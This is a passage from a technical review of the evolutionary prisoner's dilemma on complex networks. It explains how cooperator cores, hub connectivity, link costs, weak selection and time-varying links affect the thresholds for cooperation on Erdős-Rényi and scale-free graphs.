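Permanent players can exist because players using proportional imitation, unlike those using the Fermi rule, never copy a lower-scoring neighbour. But unless $b$ is a ratio of whole numbers, a permanent cooperator and a permanent defector can't be neighbours, because one would earn more and the other could copy it. Players who keep switching strategies therefore separate the two permanent groups.

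How the networks are built affects the thresholds. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues used the family of networks described in *From Scale-free to Erdos-Rényi Networks* (Gómez-Gardeñes and Moreno, 2006), in which each player outside a small starting core creates $m = 2$ links. At the scale-free end of the family, these links go preferentially to well-connected players. At the random end, they go to players chosen uniformly at random, so practically everyone still has at least two links. In a strict Erdős-Rényi graph with mean degree 4, about 1.8 per cent of players have no neighbours. These players would keep their initial strategies forever, so a large mixed population could never reach full cooperation or full defection.

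### What keeps a core of cooperators together

Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues call a connected group of permanent cooperators a cooperator core. Take a member with $k_c$ neighbours in the core. It earns at least $k_c$, while a defector next to it with $q$ cooperating neighbours earns $bq$. The member can never copy this defector if

$$q \le \frac{k_c}{b}.$$

The core is stable if this holds for every member and every neighbouring player whenever that neighbour defects. Cores need loops because, in a tree-shaped group, the players at the ends have only one neighbour in the group and earn 1 from it. A defector next to an end player earns at least $b$, so the end player may copy it. The stars that survive under best-neighbour imitation are trees, so their leaves can defect under proportional imitation.

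A ring of cooperators among defectors is the smallest kind of core. Each member has two neighbours in the ring and earns 2. A defector attached to one member earns $b$ and sometimes copies that member. While cooperating, it earns only 1 and the defectors behind it earn $b$ from it, so they do not copy it and it eventually returns to defection. If the players around the ring are not linked to one another or to a second ring member, the ring cooperates permanently, the players bordering it keep switching forever, and those beyond always defect.

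When $b$ exceeds 2, the defectors next to the ring outscore its members and the ring breaks up. This matches the result on Erdős-Rényi graphs, where the chance of finding a core drops abruptly to zero at $b = 2$. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues observed in *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007) that the last permanent cooperators at high temptations form rings.

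Scale-free networks contain many more short loops than Erdős-Rényi graphs. Up to constant factors, the number of loops of length $L$ is $(\ln N)^L$ on a scale-free network of $N$ players and $(\langle k\rangle-1)^L$ on an Erdős-Rényi graph with mean degree $\langle k\rangle$. For triangles among 4,000 players with mean degree 4, these expressions give about 570 on the scale-free network and 27 on the Erdős-Rényi graph. Many of the loops on a scale-free network also share hubs, which joins them into a single core.

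### Several cores or one

| | Erdős-Rényi | Barabási-Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Cores of permanent cooperators | Several over a wide range of $b$ | Always one, containing the hubs |
| Clusters of permanent defectors | Several at first, merging into one before $b = 2$ | Several, until everyone defects |
| Switching players | Almost the whole population at some temptations | Never close to the whole population |
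| Share of permanent cooperators as $b$ rises | Falls abruptly | Falls gradually |
| Chance of finding a core | Jumps to zero at $b = 2$ | Still 1 above $b = 2$, then fades gradually |

Just above $b = 1$, Erdős-Rényi graphs have more permanent cooperators than Barabási-Albert networks. The order reverses at moderate temptations, when the permanent cooperators on the Erdős-Rényi graphs break up into several cores. Each core has its own border with switching players, so a larger fraction of permanent cooperators is exposed to players who may defect. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues measured this fraction and found that it rises suddenly at low temptations on Erdős-Rényi graphs. It stays much smaller on Barabási-Albert networks, because many members of their single core have only permanent cooperators as neighbours.

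The core on a scale-free network loses its least connected members first. According to Poncela and colleagues, players of all degrees can be permanent cooperators when $b$ is below 1.7. Above 1.7, all players with more links than a cut-off that depends on $b$ are permanent cooperators, and almost none with fewer links are. The stability condition explains why well-connected players last longer. A defector with two links, both to core members, earns $2b$. A member with two neighbours in the core could copy that defector at any temptation above 1, but a member with ten would not do so up to $b = 5$.

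Permanent defectors do not concentrate on hubs in this way. The more a defector earns, the more often its neighbours copy it, and this lowers its later payoffs. Defectors also gain nothing from grouping together, since two defectors earn nothing from each other.

### Links between hubs

Hubs support cooperation much better when they are linked to each other. In a Barabási-Albert network, the oldest players tend to be hubs linked to other hubs. Santos and Pacheco found that cooperation dropped markedly when they removed the links between hubs, although it stayed higher than on networks with nearly equal degrees.

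Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, tested this by randomly shuffling the links of Barabási-Albert networks while keeping every player's degree. Cooperators still survived to higher temptations than on Erdős-Rényi graphs, but there were fewer of them than on the original networks. Some of the shuffled networks had more than one core, and permanent cooperators were rarer than on either the Erdős-Rényi graphs or the original networks. Between $b = 1.2$ and 1.9, switching players made up most of the population and accounted for most of the cooperation. The degree distribution alone therefore does not determine how many players always cooperate.

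Results from a network with adjustable links between hubs support the same conclusion. In *Diversity and critical behavior in prisoner's dilemma game*, Yun, Masuda and Kahng (2010) build the network by replacing a single link with a diamond of four links, then repeating this for every new link. They add a shortcut across each diamond with probability $p$. The resulting network is scale-free, and its hubs are far apart unless shortcuts connect them.

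With all the shortcuts present, almost everyone is a permanent cooperator until the temptation $b$ reaches a critical value above 1, where the share of permanent cooperators suddenly drops. Without shortcuts, permanent cooperators are relatively rare even at $b = 1$, and their share declines as $b$ rises. Yun and colleagues place the change between these behaviours near $p = 0.4$. Below this value, the largest cluster of permanent cooperators breaks up gradually as $b$ rises, while above it the cluster collapses abruptly.

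### Where is the lower threshold?

Full cooperation means that everyone is a permanent cooperator. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues report full cooperation at $b = 1$ on both kinds of network, and find that the share of permanent cooperators falls below 1 once $b$ exceeds 1. Taken literally, this puts the lower threshold $b_{c1}$ at 1. Cooperators and defectors would then coexist throughout the prisoner's dilemma below the upper threshold, as they do on the square lattice without self-interaction.

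The evidence for this is better on Barabási-Albert networks than on Erdős-Rényi graphs. On Barabási-Albert networks, the average share of cooperators exceeds the share of permanent cooperators at every temptation studied, so some players must be switching. On Erdős-Rényi graphs, the two shares are equal in a small range above $b = 1$. Switching players cooperate part of the time, which would raise the average above the share of permanent cooperators, so there can be hardly any in this range. Without switching players, a connected population must consist entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. An average slightly below 1 could then mean that a few runs ended in full defection and all the others in full cooperation. There would then be no coexistence in this range, and $b_{c1}$ could lie slightly above 1.

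Unequal degrees also remove one obstacle to full cooperation. Durán and Mulet ruled out full cooperation on random regular graphs because a lone defector there never switches. If degrees differ, a lone defector with $k$ neighbours earns $bk$, while a cooperating neighbour with $k'$ links earns $k'-1$. The defector can therefore start to cooperate if

$$k' > bk+1.$$

When $b$ is below $3/2$, a cooperator with four links can earn more than a neighbouring defector with two. But well-connected defectors convert their neighbours more quickly, so this condition alone does not show that defectors die out.

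Durán and Mulet expect no full cooperation on Erdős-Rényi graphs under best-neighbour imitation either. On random regular graphs, they found a low-temptation zone below $z/(z-1)$, but here it disappears because the best-connected players push this limit towards 1. The zone dominated by defectors also disappears, so the share of cooperators fluctuates at every temptation between 1 and 2.

Yun and colleagues' results suggest that a scale-free network can come close to full cooperation above $b = 1$ if its hubs are well connected. But the share of permanent cooperators they report is "almost equal to 1", so a few players could still be switching strategies, or a few runs could have failed to reach full cooperation. Locating $b_{c1}$ would require counting the runs that reach full cooperation at temptations on both sides of 1, on networks of several sizes.

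### The upper threshold and the size of the network

The jump at $b = 2$ on Erdős-Rényi graphs is in the probability that a core exists, not in the level of cooperation. Permanent cooperators are rare well before that, making up less than 1 per cent of the population between $b = 1.4$ and 1.6, according to Poncela and colleagues. The number of short rings stays about the same as an Erdős-Rényi graph grows, so the share of players in them shrinks towards zero. On a very large graph, a few rings could keep some cooperators alive up to $b = 2$ even if cooperation had become negligible at a lower temptation. The value of $b_{c2}$ therefore depends on whether it marks the point where the last cooperators disappear or where their share becomes too small to measure.

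On Barabási-Albert networks, the upper threshold probably depends on the number of players. The largest hub has roughly $m\sqrt{N}$ links, which for $m = 2$ is about 126 with 4,000 players and 200 with 10,000. Poncela and colleagues found more cooperation in larger networks with the same mean degree, and attribute this to the larger hubs. If hubs gain more neighbours in the core as the network grows, the stability condition implies that they keep cooperating at higher temptations.

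The threshold $b_{c2}$ might even increase without limit as the network grows. Poncela and colleagues compare this to epidemics on scale-free networks with a degree exponent of at most 3, where the infection rate needed for an epidemic falls to zero as the network grows because the variance of the degrees has no limit. The Barabási-Albert network, with an exponent of 3, is at the edge of this range. Poncela and colleagues suspect that this is why networks with slightly less unequal degrees sometimes have more than one core. They tested networks of up to 10,000 players and found no qualitative change, but this range of sizes is too small to show whether $b_{c2}$ has a finite limit.

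### How many players must cooperate at the start?

Poncela and colleagues repeated the simulations with different starting shares of randomly placed cooperators. They let each population settle for at least 10,000 generations, then measured it for another 10,000.

On Erdős-Rényi graphs, cooperation survives at higher temptations only if the starting share of cooperators exceeds a minimum that depends on $b$. On Barabási-Albert networks, any starting share above zero gives an average level of cooperation above zero throughout the coexistence region. On both networks, cooperation rises with the starting share and levels off well before that share reaches 1.

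On Barabási-Albert networks, cooperation can still die out in a population that starts with a few cooperators. If 1 per cent of the players start as cooperators, there is roughly a one in ten chance that they include at least one of the ten largest hubs. The average over a thousand runs can be above zero even if cooperation dies out in some of them.

On Erdős-Rényi graphs, Poncela and colleagues found the same share of permanent cooperators for every starting share of cooperators they compared. Starting with more cooperators led to more switching players and fewer permanent defectors, which raised the average level of cooperation at high temptations. Permanent cooperators must still disappear when the starting share is too low for any cooperation to survive, but this hardly changes the averages if permanent cooperators are already very rare at the temptations where this happens.

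On Barabási-Albert networks, the share of permanent cooperators depends moderately on the starting share of cooperators when $b$ is below 1.7. Above that, the starting share hardly matters, and a player's degree determines whether it belongs to the core of permanent cooperators. There is only one core whatever the starting share. The average level of cooperation depends on the starting share at all temptations on Barabási-Albert networks, but mainly at high temptations on Erdős-Rényi graphs. Because more initial cooperators let cooperation survive to a higher $b$, a published upper threshold for an Erdős-Rényi graph needs to include the starting share.

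### Two hubs that keep a population switching forever

In simulations, a player who switches for 10,000 generations might still settle down later. Floría and colleagues constructed a network on which they could prove that switching never ends. It has four parts:

- a group $F$ of $n_F$ players, linked to one another in any way
- a hub that defects at the start and is linked to everyone in $F$
- a hub that cooperates at the start and is linked to everyone in $F$ and in a further group $C$
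- the group $C$ of $n_C$ players, who all cooperate at the start and have no links to $F$ or to the defecting hub

The proof for the weak game under proportional imitation has three steps.

1. The defecting hub never switches. A cooperator in $F$ with $q$ cooperating neighbours in $F$ earns $q+1$, including 1 from the cooperating hub. The defecting hub is linked to that player and to all $q$ of those neighbours, so it earns at least $b(q+1)$, which is more.
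2. The cooperating hub never switches if $C$ is large enough. The hub earns at least $n_C$ from this group. A defector in $F$ earns at most $b(k_F+1)$, where $k_F$ is the largest number of links that any player in $F$ has to others in $F$. The hub is safe if
$$n_C > b(k_F+1).$$
The players in $C$ then have only cooperating neighbours and never switch either.
3. Everyone in $F$ can always switch. A cooperator in $F$ may pick the defecting hub, and a defector may pick the cooperating hub. Both hubs earn more than the players who would copy them. Each player may also keep its strategy, so any pattern of strategies in $F$ can follow any other in a single step.

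With $b = 1.5$ and at most four links per player within $F$, eight players in $C$ are enough, however large $F$ is. Neither full cooperation nor full defection can occur, and the population settles into a unique long-run distribution over the possible patterns. Cooperators and defectors therefore coexist permanently even in a small population, unlike under the Fermi rule. Floría and colleagues point out that simulated scale-free networks often contain similar arrangements, in which a cooperating hub and a defecting hub compete for the neighbours they share.

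If the players in $F$ have no links to one another, their long-run level of cooperation is easy to calculate. Let $c$ be the share of cooperators in $F$, and suppose that $F$ is very large and $C$ is negligible in comparison. The cooperating hub earns about $cn_F$ and the defecting hub about $bcn_F$. Each player in $F$ picks one of the two hubs with equal probability. A defector therefore switches with probability $c/(2b)$ per step and a cooperator with probability $c/2$. The two flows balance when

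$$(1-c)\,\frac{c}{2b} = c\,\frac{c}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{1}{1+b}.$$

At $b = 1.5$, 40 per cent of the players in $F$ cooperate at any time. The share declines smoothly as $b$ rises, with no transition.

Links within $F$ change this. Floría and colleagues simulated 4,000 players in $F$, each linked to four others in $F$ in a random regular graph. As they made $C$ smaller relative to $F$, the fluctuations in cooperation developed a peak at a critical temptation, $b^*$. They interpret this as a phase transition between high and low cooperation. Both strategies persist above and below $b^*$, so it lies inside the coexistence region and is neither $b_{c1}$ nor $b_{c2}$. The plotted simulations all use the same number of players in $F$, so showing that the peak grows without limit would require larger populations.

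Floría and colleagues explain the transition by what happens between the times a player copies a hub. When cooperators are rare, these times are far apart, and an isolated cooperator soon copies a defecting neighbour. A cooperator with two cooperating neighbours in $F$ earns 3, including 1 from the cooperating hub, while a defector next to it typically earns $2b$, from that cooperator and the hub. The cooperator can therefore keep cooperating if $b < 3/2$. Such groups rarely form by chance, so $b$ has to be low enough for them to last and grow. This argument implies that $b^*$ is below $3/2$ but does not give its exact value.

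Mean-field theory does not predict this transition because it assumes that every player in $F$ has the same share of cooperating neighbours, which leaves out the chance clusters that protect cooperators. In the mean-field equation of Floría and colleagues, with four internal links and a negligible group $C$, cooperation declines smoothly from 50 per cent at $b = 1$ to 21 per cent at 1.5 and 7 per cent at 2.

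Averaging separately over players of each degree does not solve the problem. Poncela and colleagues tried this in a 2009 study of scale-free networks with randomly placed links. If $\ell$ is the chance that a link leads to a cooperator, a cooperator with $k$ links earns $k\ell$ and a defector with $k$ links earns $bk\ell$. Both strategies still meet the same share of cooperators, as in a well-mixed population, and from random starts the calculation predicts full defection as soon as $b$ exceeds 1. It predicts lasting cooperation only if the best-connected players all start as cooperators, and then it roughly agrees with simulations.

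## Scale-free networks when links cost something or selection is weak

In the weak prisoner's dilemma no payoff is negative, so an extra neighbour cannot lower a player's total. This is part of the reason hubs are influential. They lose much of that influence if maintaining each link reduces a player's payoff, or if payoffs hardly affect whom players copy.

### Paying for each link

In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) subtracted the same cost $\gamma$ from every payoff in the weak game. Defecting against a cooperator still earns $b - 1$ more than cooperating, so the dilemma is unchanged. A cooperator with $k$ neighbours, of whom $n$ cooperate, earns $n - \gamma k$, and a defector in the same place earns $bn - \gamma k$.

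Like any constant added to every payoff, the cost has no effect if all players have the same degree. In general, it changes the difference $U_x - U_y$ between two players' totals by $-\gamma(k_x - k_y)$, which lowers the total of the player with more neighbours relative to the other's.

Take a cooperating hub with 50 neighbours. One of them is a defector with two links, whose only cooperating neighbour is the hub. The defector earns $b - 2\gamma$, so the hub scores higher only if $n > b + 48\gamma$. At $b = 1.1$ this gives:

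| Cost per link | Cooperating neighbours the hub needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.24 | 13 |
| 0.58 | 29 |
| 1 | 50 |

A hub that starts with 25 cooperating neighbours outscores this defector only if the cost is below about 0.5.

Masuda simulated 5,000 players with a mean degree of 8, on Barabási-Albert networks and on random regular graphs. Half the players cooperated at the start, and they used proportional imitation for 5,000 generations. As expected, the cost made no difference on the random regular graphs. On the Barabási-Albert networks, the outcome depended on which of three ranges the cost fell in:

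- Below about 0.24, players with more links earned more and switched strategy less often, and cooperation was high, as it is without a cost.
- Between 0.24 and about 2, players with more links earned less and switched more often. At a cost of 0.3, the Barabási-Albert networks had more cooperators than the random regular graphs only up to $b = 1.4$. At a cost of 0.6 this limit was 1.1, and at a cost of 1 the advantage was gone.
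- Above 2, players with few links lost the least, and they kept their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. About half the population was therefore still cooperating when the simulations ended, whatever the temptation.

The last result looks like coexistence, but Masuda attributes it to the slow dynamics and expects cooperation to fall in much longer runs.

Dividing each player's total by its number of links also removes the advantage hubs get from playing more games. A cooperator's score becomes $n/k - \gamma$, so the cost $\gamma$ cancels when two players' scores are compared. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, found that averaging payoffs in this way can completely remove the advantage of unequal degrees.

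### An abrupt drop in cooperation

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi (2025), in *Phase transitions in the prisoner’s dilemma game on the Barabási-Albert graph*, used the same payoffs with the Fermi rule. Their networks had 10,000 players and a mean degree of 4, and players updated one at a time. The noise was very low, at $K = 0.01$, so a player copied a neighbour whose payoff was 0.05 lower only about once in 150 tries. At each update, a player also adopted the opposite strategy by mistake with a probability of 0.001. For each combination of temptation and cost, they did 1,000 runs with different networks and random starts. Each run went through 100,000 Monte Carlo steps before they averaged the level of cooperation over another 1,000.

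When links cost little or nothing, nearly everyone cooperates. At a temptation of $b = 1.1$, cooperation drops abruptly when the link cost reaches about 0.58, and the two strategies then coexist. This critical cost falls as the temptation rises. With the cost fixed at 0.58, near-full cooperation therefore ends at a temptation of about 1.1.

This border lies inside the prisoner's dilemma and resembles the lower threshold $b_{c1}$. It is not strictly $b_{c1}$, because mistakes keep creating new defectors, about ten per step in a population of 10,000. Neither all-cooperate nor all-defect is an absorbing state in this model.

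The result fits Masuda's finding that scale-free networks lose their advantage above $b = 1.1$ when the cost is 0.6. The agreement is approximate because Masuda's networks had twice the mean degree and the players used a different copying rule.

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi also calculated the critical cost with a pair approximation that allows for unequal degrees. At $b = 1.1$, it predicts full cooperation at a cost of 0.5901 and almost total defection at 0.5902, so they put the critical cost at 0.59015. This is close to the simulated value of 0.58, but the approximation is wrong about what happens above the critical cost, where many cooperators survive in the simulations. They report that the approximation works better at low temptations and low costs.

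The equations suggest why the drop is abrupt. If a fraction $q$ of cooperators' neighbours cooperate, the average payoff of a cooperator next to a defector is

$$\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle}(q-\gamma)-q,$$

where $\langle k\rangle$ is the mean degree and $\langle k^2\rangle$ is the mean of the squared degrees. The ratio $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree of a neighbour. It is roughly 10 on these networks, even though the average player has only four links, because hubs are neighbours of so many players. The payoff is positive only if $q$ is somewhat larger than the cost. Once cooperation starts to decline, $q$ falls, cooperating hubs earn less and fewer players copy them, which lowers $q$ further.

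### Switching near the critical cost

In a small range of costs around the critical value, a single population switches back and forth between near-full cooperation and coexistence, so a histogram of its cooperation level over time has two peaks. The average over the whole period falls between them, at a level where the population spends little time.

Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi attribute the switching to hubs. When a cooperating hub defects by mistake, its neighbours copy it until their defection lowers the hub's score. Cooperation soon recovers if the link cost is low, but near the critical cost it can stay low until other hubs change strategy.

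As the network grows, the range of costs in which the population switches becomes narrower and the critical cost approaches a fixed value. Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi conjecture that in an infinite population the range shrinks to a single point. An abrupt drop and a histogram with two peaks would normally suggest a discontinuous phase transition, like one in the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which each site points up or down. At low temperature and with no external field, a small Ising magnet on a square lattice switches between mostly up and mostly down. The time between switches grows very rapidly with the size of the magnet, so an infinite one stays in its initial state forever and therefore has two stationary states.

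In the simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the average time before a switch did not depend on the number of players. An infinite population would then keep switching between the two states, so Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi conclude that it cannot have two separate stationary states. Their explanation is again the hubs. A large magnet reverses only if a great many sites change direction, but one hub's mistake can switch a whole network, and each hub makes a mistake about once in 1,000 steps however large the population is. However, they simulated only finite networks, and a switching time that grows very slowly with population size could look constant over the sizes they tested.

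### Random changes of strategy

Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003), in *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, simulated Nowak and May's game on records of real social networks and let players occasionally choose a strategy at random. Cooperation jumped between fairly steady levels and also had sudden spikes. Holme and colleagues attribute this behaviour to unequal degrees combined with few links between the best-connected players.

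If such random changes are frequent enough, they undo the high cooperation on scale-free networks. *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks* (2017) found that on Barabási-Albert networks, these changes replace full cooperation or full defection with a mix of cooperators and defectors. Szabó and Fáth note that a cooperating hub can prevail over a defecting one only if random influences on their neighbours are not too strong.

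Near-full cooperation survived in Miękisz and Mohamadichamgavi's model, where the rate of mistakes was 0.001. At a rate of 0.01, each hub would make a mistake about once in 100 steps instead of once in 1,000, leaving its neighbours far less time to recover before the next one. Network structure also matters, because cooperation can withstand fairly frequent random changes on networks designed for this purpose, in which hubs have many links to one another and many neighbours with very few links.

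### When payoffs barely affect copying

A largely separate line of research assumes weak selection, which means that payoffs have very little influence on whom players copy. (It has nothing to do with the weak prisoner's dilemma.) Researchers in this field usually study the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give a neighbour a benefit $B$. The literature writes the benefit as $b$, but here $b$ remains the temptation. The payoffs are:

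| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $B-c$ | $-c$ |
| Player defects | $B$ | $0$ |

Dividing all the payoffs by $B - c$ sets the reward for mutual cooperation to 1. The temptation is then $B/(B-c)$ and the sucker's payoff is $-c/(B-c)$. Hauert and Szabó used this game, with $r = c/(B-c)$ and a temptation of $1+r$. A high ratio of benefit to cost therefore gives a temptation just above 1. If the cost is positive, the game is never the weak prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator who meets a defector always earns less than zero.

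The best-known result concerns death-birth updating. In each step, a random player gives up its strategy and adopts that of one of its neighbours. A neighbour's chance of being the model is proportional to its fitness, defined as $1 + \delta$ times its payoff, where $\delta$ is very small. As Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, state the rule, selection favours cooperation on a large network where everyone has $k$ neighbours if

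$$\frac{B}{c} > k.$$

As before, "favours" means only that a single cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds $1/N$.

*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2024) explains the rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete to be copied by the same neighbour. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. If payoffs are averages over $k$ games, this raises the cooperator's payoff by $B/k$, while cooperating lowers it by $c$. The cooperator therefore has the higher payoff when $B/k > c$.

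With four neighbours, the rule gives $r < 1/3$, or a temptation below $4/3$. Under the Fermi rule with $K = 0.1$, cooperators on the square lattice die out at $r = 0.0211$, where the benefit is 48 times the cost. The two limits come from different copying rules. The first applies to a single cooperator's chance of taking over, and the second is the point where cooperators stop persisting in a large population.

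Meng and colleagues extend the condition to games with any payoffs. If $C^*$ is the critical ratio of benefit to cost in the donation game, cooperation is favoured over defection when

$$R > P + (T-S)\,\frac{C^*-1}{C^*+1}.$$

In the weak prisoner's dilemma this condition becomes $b < (C^*+1)/(C^*-1)$. On a large network where every node has $k$ neighbours, $C^* = k$, so the limit on $b$ is $5/3$ for four neighbours and $9/7$ for eight. Cooperation is "favoured" here if one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

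These limits do not carry over to the Fermi rule, which is a pairwise comparison rule: a player compares its payoff with one random neighbour's. Ohtsuki and Nowak found that on networks with equal degrees, weak selection under such rules favours the strategy that earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the donation game, this is always defection, which earns $c$ more, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. In the weak game, a cooperator earns $1/2$ on average and a defector earns $b/2$, so the border is at $b = 1$. This agrees with the square lattice without self-interaction, where the upper threshold $b_{c2}$ approaches 1 as noise grows without limit.

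Under weak selection, players copy one another almost at random. Without mistakes, this eventually leaves only one strategy, so there is no range of lasting coexistence between full cooperation and full defection. At the critical ratio, a single cooperator's chance of taking over passes $1/N$, but full defection remains by far the most common result. The outcome does not change abruptly there, and the critical ratio is neither $b_{c1}$ nor $b_{c2}$.

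### Unequal degrees raise the critical ratio

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, tested the rule on four kinds of network with 100 players and a mean degree of about 4. The critical ratio was lowest on random regular graphs, higher on small-world networks, higher still on Erdős-Rényi graphs and highest on scale-free networks.

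They also derived an approximation that ignores correlations between neighbours' strategies. If all links have the same strength, it simplifies to

$$\left(\frac{B}{c}\right)^{\!*} \approx \frac{N-2\eta}{N/\langle k\rangle-2\eta}, \qquad \eta=\frac{\langle k^2\rangle}{\langle k\rangle^2}.$$

(The published formula has an extra $N$ in the denominator, but the inequality it is derived from gives this version.) Here $\eta$ measures how unequal the degrees are, and it equals 1 when they are all the same. For 100 players with a mean degree of 4, the formula gives a critical ratio of 4.26 on the random regular graph and 4.60 on the scale-free network, where $\eta = 2.07$.

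The effect is larger on small, dense networks. With 100 players and a mean degree of 12, raising $\eta$ from 1 to 2 increases the critical ratio from 15.5 to 22. The effect almost disappears on large, sparse networks. With 10,000 players and a mean degree of 4, the critical ratio is 4.007 even at $\eta = 3$. Meng and colleagues likewise find that the critical ratio approaches the mean degree on large networks with unequal degrees, provided all players update equally often.

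### Why hubs can help or hinder cooperation

These results seem to contradict the high cooperation that Santos and Pacheco found on scale-free networks, partly because the studies measure different things. Santos and Pacheco started with half cooperators and measured their long-run share, while the weak-selection studies start with a single cooperator and measure the chance that cooperation takes over. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, showed that under weak selection this chance is greater if the first cooperator has more neighbours. But a randomly placed cooperator is rarely a hub. In a large Barabási-Albert network with a mean degree of 4, half the players have only two links.

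The copying rule also matters, because a cooperating hub sustains cooperation only if it keeps cooperating long enough for its neighbours to copy it. Under proportional imitation, it usually does, as in the earlier example of two competing hubs. Under death-birth updating, a hub must adopt a neighbour's strategy every time it updates, and with weak selection it picks that neighbour almost at random. If five of a cooperating hub's 50 neighbours defect, the hub has about a 10 per cent chance of becoming a defector at each update.

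Meng and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first measured the long-run share of cooperators under death-birth updating, starting from a mixed population. Unequal degrees reduced that share, so the different measures cannot be the whole explanation. They then returned to takeovers by a single cooperator and let each player update at a rate inversely proportional to its degree, so that a hub with 50 neighbours updated one fiftieth as often as a player with one neighbour. On networks of about 100 players with a mean degree of 6, this reversed the order of the critical ratios, making the ratio highest on the lattice and lowest on the scale-free network, where it fell below the mean degree. When hubs updated more often than other players, their disadvantage grew.

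Weakening the links between hubs can also reverse the order. Wang, Yi and colleagues made each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of the two players' degrees, and stronger links counted more in both payoffs and copying. Scale-free networks then had a lower critical ratio than random regular graphs, where this change makes no difference. On a recorded friendship network of 34 karate club members, the critical ratio fell from 7.35 to 3.68.

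This seems to conflict with the finding that links between hubs support cooperation under proportional imitation. Under that rule, a cooperating hub collects a payoff from every cooperating neighbour and seldom switches. The weak-selection model averages payoffs, so a hub gains nothing from playing more games. Mutual cooperation arises more easily between players with few links than between hubs, and the new link strengths give those players more influence.

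### Networks that change over time

The disadvantage of unequal degrees can also disappear if the links change over time. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Temporality modulates the effect of network heterogeneity on cooperation fixation*, started from scale-free or random regular networks of 200 players with a mean degree of 6. Only a random fraction $p$ of the links was active at any time. A new fraction was drawn, regardless of the players' strategies, after every $g$ updates, each by one randomly chosen player. Players added up their payoffs from the donation game, and selection was weak.

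With all links permanently active, the scale-free network had a higher critical ratio than the random regular graph, as usual. With 30 per cent of the links active, an average of 1.8 per player, it had a lower critical ratio at every value of $g$ compared. The random regular graph was also better for cooperation with 70 per cent active.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by the speed at which strategies spread. Even when a cooperator is less likely to take over a fixed scale-free network than a fixed random regular graph, a successful takeover is faster on the scale-free network, because hubs pass a strategy on to many neighbours. Cooperators there can therefore form clusters within the $g$ updates before the links change. Strategies spread more slowly on a random regular graph, so the links often change before clusters form.

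This speed advantage shrinks when more links are active, while the disadvantage in the chance of taking over grows. The speed advantage also matters less when the links change more slowly. If $g$ is very large, one strategy takes over before the first change, so the network is effectively fixed. The share of active links at which the random regular graph becomes better therefore falls as $g$ increases.

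Li and colleagues found the same pattern in recorded contacts between people at a conference, in a hospital ward, at a high school and in an office. They divided each record into successive networks and compared these with networks that had the same number of links but nearly equal degrees. Among the 113 conference participants, unequal degrees made a single cooperator more likely to take over when each network covered 30 minutes of contacts, but less likely when each covered six hours and so contained many more links.
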